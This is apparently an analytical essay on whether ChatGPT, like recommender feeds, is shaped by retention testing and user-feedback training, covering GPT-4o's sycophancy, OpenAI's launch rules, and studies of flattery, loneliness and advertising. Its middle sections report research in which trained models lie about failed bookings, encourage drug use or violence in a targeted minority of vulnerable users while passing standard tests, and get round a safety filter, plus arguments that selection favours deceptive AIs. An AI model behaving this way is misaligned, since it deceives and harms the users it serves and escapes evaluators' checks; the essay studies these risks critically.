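In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley asked whether outsiders could have seen people's growing emotional involvement with ChatGPT before April 2025. They analyzed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written between December 2022 and November 2025, using software that grouped the posts by topic without a preset list. Between January 2023 and November 2025, posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total to 3.0%. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to climb around May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

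Dai and colleagues then ran a monitoring method through the archive day by day, as if the posts were arriving live. The method compares a topic's current frequency with its past frequency and raises an alert once there is strong evidence of growth beyond a 5% margin. They capped the chance of any false alarm at 10%, however long the monitoring continued. The earliest alert about therapy came on October 29, 2024, six months before the April update. The method used only public posts, so it wasn't held back by the lack of access to company data that slowed research on feeds.

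The result depends partly on hindsight, because the researchers knew by 2026 that therapy was a topic worth watching. When they used topics the software had learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, there was no alert. Reddit users are also younger and more often male than ChatGPT users in general, and people post what they find remarkable, which may not be what they do most. Dai and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4o caused the rise. Many posts about therapy were grateful, so an alert in October would have justified an investigation but would not have shown harm.

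Dai and colleagues date the alert to months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect. That is correct for the growth in emotional use, but OpenAI had raised the possibility earlier, in about 300 words on emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o. A year later Altman wrote that the company had been closely tracking such use "for the past year or so". If so, OpenAI knew about as early as an outside monitor could have, but its launch process still had no test for emotional reliance in April 2025.

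### New launch rules and the end of GPT-4o

In its May post, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with model behavior, including personality, even when the A/B results look good. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Its first statement had also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in training. Sycophancy thus became what a feed company would call a protected metric. Protecting it should prevent another update like HH, but this approach works only for faults that somebody has thought to measure.

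OpenAI kept its growth target. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Mark Zuckerberg defended time spent as a metric with the same argument.

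OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August, but users protested and it restored the model for paying customers within days. Dai and colleagues found that at least 30.5% of the forum's complaints about GPT-5 in the first week involved emotional engagement, although OpenAI's researchers had classed only about 2% of ChatGPT messages as involving it. In October, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Altman announced a new version that would behave more in the ways people had liked in GPT-4o.

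On February 13, 2026, OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though developers could still use it through the API. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates this at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates demand because only paying customers had been able to choose the model since August 2025.

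More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026), and one woman told the BBC that the "death" of her AI husband had left her in tears. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) calls the decision to retire the model a "calculated breach of trust". Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks that a friendly chatbot can help isolated people practice social skills, and that some users would grieve for it as they would for a friend.

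The protests are evidence that these people valued GPT-4o, but people also protest when they lose something they wish they didn't depend on. Asking the same users several months later whether they still wanted it back would help distinguish the two cases.

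## Whether the precedent carries over to AI products

The April 2025 update was a single launch, and a company can get one launch wrong for many reasons. The claim that chatbots will follow the same path as recommender feeds is about what happens over dozens of launches if a company keeps only the model updates that maintain or raise retention.

By the same reasoning as for feeds, that rule selects for anything that brings people back. Useful answers do, but so might flattery, a needless question at the end of each answer, or a manner that makes people fond of the chatbot. People can become fond of a chatbot quickly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some outside testers of ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024 told it "I'll miss you" when they finished.

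In September 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, for $1.1 billion in stock (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B*). In its announcement, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), OpenAI credited Statsig's software with a "central role in how we ship" and said it expected the purchase to speed up experiments. Raji, Statsig's founder, who had led consumer engineering at Meta for a decade, took charge of product engineering for ChatGPT.

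OpenAI's purchase of Statsig shows that it wants to test more, but not which metrics it uses to decide. Platforms have trouble forecasting long-term use from a week of data, and Sigerson and colleagues, one of whom works at Statsig, write only that this problem "may exist for chatbots" when a company changes the model or its system prompt.

### How much a launch decision can carry

The most serious objection is that launch decisions contain too little information to shape a chatbot. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A decision to ship or drop a change therefore carries at most one bit, and less if the company usually drops changes. In the worked example, where 8.3% of proposals shipped, each decision carries about 0.41 bits. At that rate, a platform gets about 4,100 bits a year from 10,000 tests and about 41,000 from 100,000.

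OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If it picked each from five finished candidates, each choice carried 2.3 bits of information, or about 12 bits for the year. Twelve bits can distinguish about 3,000 possible sequences of choices, which is very few compared with everything a language model can say. A new generation of model can also undo earlier drift, as GPT-5 partly did by being less validating, whereas a feed mostly keeps its accumulated changes.

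However, a decision that carries few bits can still change a product a lot, because the number of bits limits only how finely a company can steer. One bit is enough to choose a flattering model over a candid one if both are on the shortlist. The best of five candidates scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on whatever the test measures. If flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with test scores across candidates, picking the winner raises flattery by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. Five rounds would raise it by 2.9 if each round starts from the previous winner and the candidates keep varying as much. How much users would notice depends on how different the candidates are, and HH differed enough from its predecessor for people to complain within two days.

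A company can also test much more than finished models. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt overnight in April 2025 without retraining the model. Teams could test the wording of that prompt, suggested follow-up questions, notifications and memory features as often as a feed team tests ranking weights. Ten thousand tests would amount to the same 4,100 bits as on a feed. In its announcement about Statsig, OpenAI didn't disclose how many experiments it runs, so counting only model updates could understate the selection on ChatGPT by a factor of hundreds.

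### Training on what users like

Training on user feedback uses far more information than any launch rule. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of those choices. People involved called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

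If ChatGPT shows a million pairs of answers a day and people pick the one they really prefer only 60% of the time, because they are hurried or careless, each choice carries about 0.029 bits, for a total of 29,000 bits a day. A day and a half of such choices would hold as much information as a year of launch decisions at a platform running 100,000 tests. This comparison overstates the information from the A/B tests, since noise also affects launch decisions. It may also overstate how much the model learns in training, because many of the choices repeat each other and OpenAI uses only a summary of them.

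Choices between two answers also give more specific feedback than A/B tests. An A/B test compares whole models, so a gain in retention could come from any of a model's behaviors. Because each choice concerns a single reply, training on these choices can teach a model to praise people's poems while still correcting their tax returns.

User signals can make a model better, since people often prefer the more useful answer. But Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. They also report that OpenAI kept relying on the signals after GPT-4o proved popular, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This supports the view that the company chose to take the risk, even if nobody intended the model to flatter users.

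User feedback still shapes OpenAI's products. In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and called in a memo for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism interprets this as a stronger push for engagement, even at the cost of more sycophancy, but it could also mean giving less weight to thumbs-ups for flattery. In 2026, OpenAI said in its release notes that the tone and conversational flow of GPT‑5.3 Instant, a new model for quick answers, directly reflected user feedback.

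### What training on approval can produce

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, a model answered the users, another language model rated the answers as the users might, and training made the liked answers more likely. The starting model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well in almost all test conversations.

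Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error got a thumbs-down. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible to this, and gave them background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the kind of evaluation OpenAI added after April 2025 could miss a fault like this.

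Two remedies worked poorly. Training on up to 75% safety examples did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. Using another model to filter out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

Williams and colleagues wrote the ratings so that harmful answers would win approval from some users, and they concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but doesn't measure how common they are. OpenAI also combines user ratings with signals for accuracy and safety, which the experiment mostly did not do. The targeting result is still the most worrying one for chatbots, because it requires only a small group of users whose approval poorly reflects their interests.

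El and Zou (2025) found similar effects in *Moloch's Bargain* when they trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users.

| Setting | Gain in what training rewarded | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

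This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so a 188.6% rise could mean going from one false post in 100 to about three, or from ten to about 29. The social media result also connects chatbots to recommender feeds, since a person who uses a chatbot to write posts may be passing on whatever the feed rewards.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while people decide which ones get computing power. In this model, if deceiving human judges makes a system more likely to be continued, selection favors deception as well as real ability. Harris suggests basing the decision on objective tasks instead of human judgment, which would be easy for mathematics but hard for marriage advice. The proof assumes that every system has some chance of producing a successor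 identical to itself, which may not hold when a company redesigns its models by hand.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) extends the argument to competition between companies and countries, and predicts that the most successful AI agents will be selfish and deceptive. The evidence on chatbots supports the narrower claim that selecting for approval can produce behavior their designers didn't want.

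### Why people like flattery, and what it does to them

Real people also prefer flattering answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

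The researchers then randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An experiment in which 804 people read about invented conflicts showed the same pattern, with larger effects on their judgment.

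These results suggest that r, the correlation between effects on engagement and on welfare, is negative for changes that make a chatbot more flattering. An A/B test that measured ratings and return visits would favor the chatbot that left people less able to resolve a conflict. But the experiments measured people's stated intention to return after one conversation, not whether they returned. They also do not show what share of the updates companies propose would increase flattery, and an update that improves accuracy could raise both retention and welfare.

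A longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026), suggests that the effects don't fade after the first conversation. It included five experiments with 3,075 people in total, one lasting three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, people using sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world interactions. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

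Such conversations may be common. About 15% of ChatGPT chats seek life advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal OpenAI document described in a New York Times report and summarized in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's researchers warned that the relationship advice could inflame emotions instead of resolving problems.

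### Two weeks without an assistant

Experiments on sycophancy compare one chatbot with another, but a trial published in November 2026 compared using AI assistants with giving them up. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

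Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.03), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. That group also reported seeing more people in person and feeling more social support. Two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The trial found no effect on mood or broader wellbeing, unlike the large Facebook trial, in which quitting slightly improved mood.

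The participants mostly used ChatGPT for work and practical tasks, and only 3.2% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think the assistant had been replacing small exchanges with other people. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas during the two weeks, though only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

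If that explanation is right, it complicates the case against flattery, because a chatbot could make people lonelier by being more useful. An update that gave better recipes would raise retention for a good reason and pass a test for sycophancy, yet people might ask their relatives for recipes less often. Whether they would be worse off overall depends on how much the better answers helped them. The trial found no significant change in hours worked, but it didn't measure how well people worked without the assistant.

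The result is fragile for several reasons:

- Zhao and colleagues chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, so an estimate of 0.10 that barely reaches significance may be too high, for the same reason that launched changes look better than they are.
- About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Correcting for this gave similar estimates.
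- Everyone knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and people rated their own loneliness.
- Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who valued it most.

Among participants who finished the trial, 81% of the 14-day group fully complied, and the incomplete compliance of the rest would tend to make the measured effect too small. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the reduction did not depend on how many minutes a day they used AI. This is evidence against the idea that time spent drives the harm, and it suggests that a daily time limit, like the one in Meta's settlement, would not address this problem.

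### Where chatbots differ from feeds

| | Feeds | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Mostly advertising | Subscriptions and business customers, with advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026 |
| What one launch can change | Which posts people see, and in what order | The wording, tone and candor of every answer |
| Written standards | Mostly rules about which posts to remove or demote | Rules about how the product itself should behave |
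| Judgment in launches | Managers can overrule a metric | Managers can too, and OpenAI has promised to block launches over behavior even when tests look good |
| How soon users notice | Usually slowly, since nobody sees the feed the old ranking would have produced | Quickly if most answers change, slowly if only a few people's do |

AI products and recommender systems are becoming more alike in how they earn revenue. When a subscriber pays a flat fee, each extra answer adds to the company's computing costs but not to its revenue, so the most profitable subscribers ask little and keep renewing. Advertising gives the company a reason to want more conversations. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free tier and its cheapest paid tier, and by August had launched them in five more countries, including Brazil and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing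 ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

Altman once called advertising a "last resort", but OpenAI has since started charging advertisers by the click. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* points out that this ties the company's revenue more closely to what users do. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if that is true, the company can still earn more by getting people to ask more questions. In an essay reprinted by DT Next, former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig argues that Facebook's early promises gradually eroded under pressure from advertising and that OpenAI's may already be eroding.

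Written standards have been more useful for chatbots than for feeds. OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior, the Model Spec, rule out constant flattery and agreement because sycophancy erodes trust, as Fortune pointed out at the time. OpenAI could therefore be held to its own rule over HH. It is harder to write a rule against a feed showing slightly more angry posts, because no single post is at fault. But the Model Spec doesn't fully protect a model from the influence of user approval, since OpenAI also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply the principles.

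OpenAI has also made changes that some loyal users disliked. According to Fortune (2026), people attached to GPT-4o complained that GPT-5.2 had extra guardrails to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. If OpenAI had strictly selected for retaining these users, it would have rejected the guardrails. But they were a small minority by then, so this is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a safeguard lowered retention among all users.

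The quick reaction to HH is less reassuring than it looks. People noticed the problem because the model flattered almost everybody and the screenshots were funny. If it had flattered only the 2% of users who were most dependent on it, nobody would have posted screenshots, and those users would have been the least likely to complain.

### What OpenAI says it measures

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It added that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The same post said that OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) said more bluntly, "We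 do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

None of these statements includes a rule for deciding which product changes to launch, and all of them could be true of a company that selects for retention. Feed companies also preferred daily active users to minutes as a goal, and a chatbot that people consult briefly every morning out of habit would do well on that measure.

The advertising test comes closest to showing such a rule in use. In March 2026 OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of people dismissing ads, and cited both as reasons to expand to more countries. Trust served as something like a protected metric. But OpenAI didn't say how it measured trust or how large a drop it could have detected. It also didn't report whether the ads affected users' wellbeing.

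OpenAI presents growth in use as success in its public reports. It wrote in a post about its business model that daily and weekly active users kept reaching all-time highs, and *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) reported that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task the longer they have it. Growth like this could come from improvements in the product or from people coming to depend on it.

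Outside data show time spent moving the other way. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that daily time per active ChatGPT user fell from 25.2 minutes to 20.6 between March 2 and May 11, 2026, and by 14.5% among the most engaged tenth of users, according to Digiday, which found no direct link to the ads. The decline is evidence against the idea that every launch makes ChatGPT harder to put down, but it is compatible with selection for retention. If 100 people average 25.2 minutes a day and another 30 start opening the app for five minutes each, the average falls to about 20.5 minutes while the number of daily users rises by 30%. New light users probably don't explain the whole decline among the heaviest users, who may have switched to rivals or finished their work faster.
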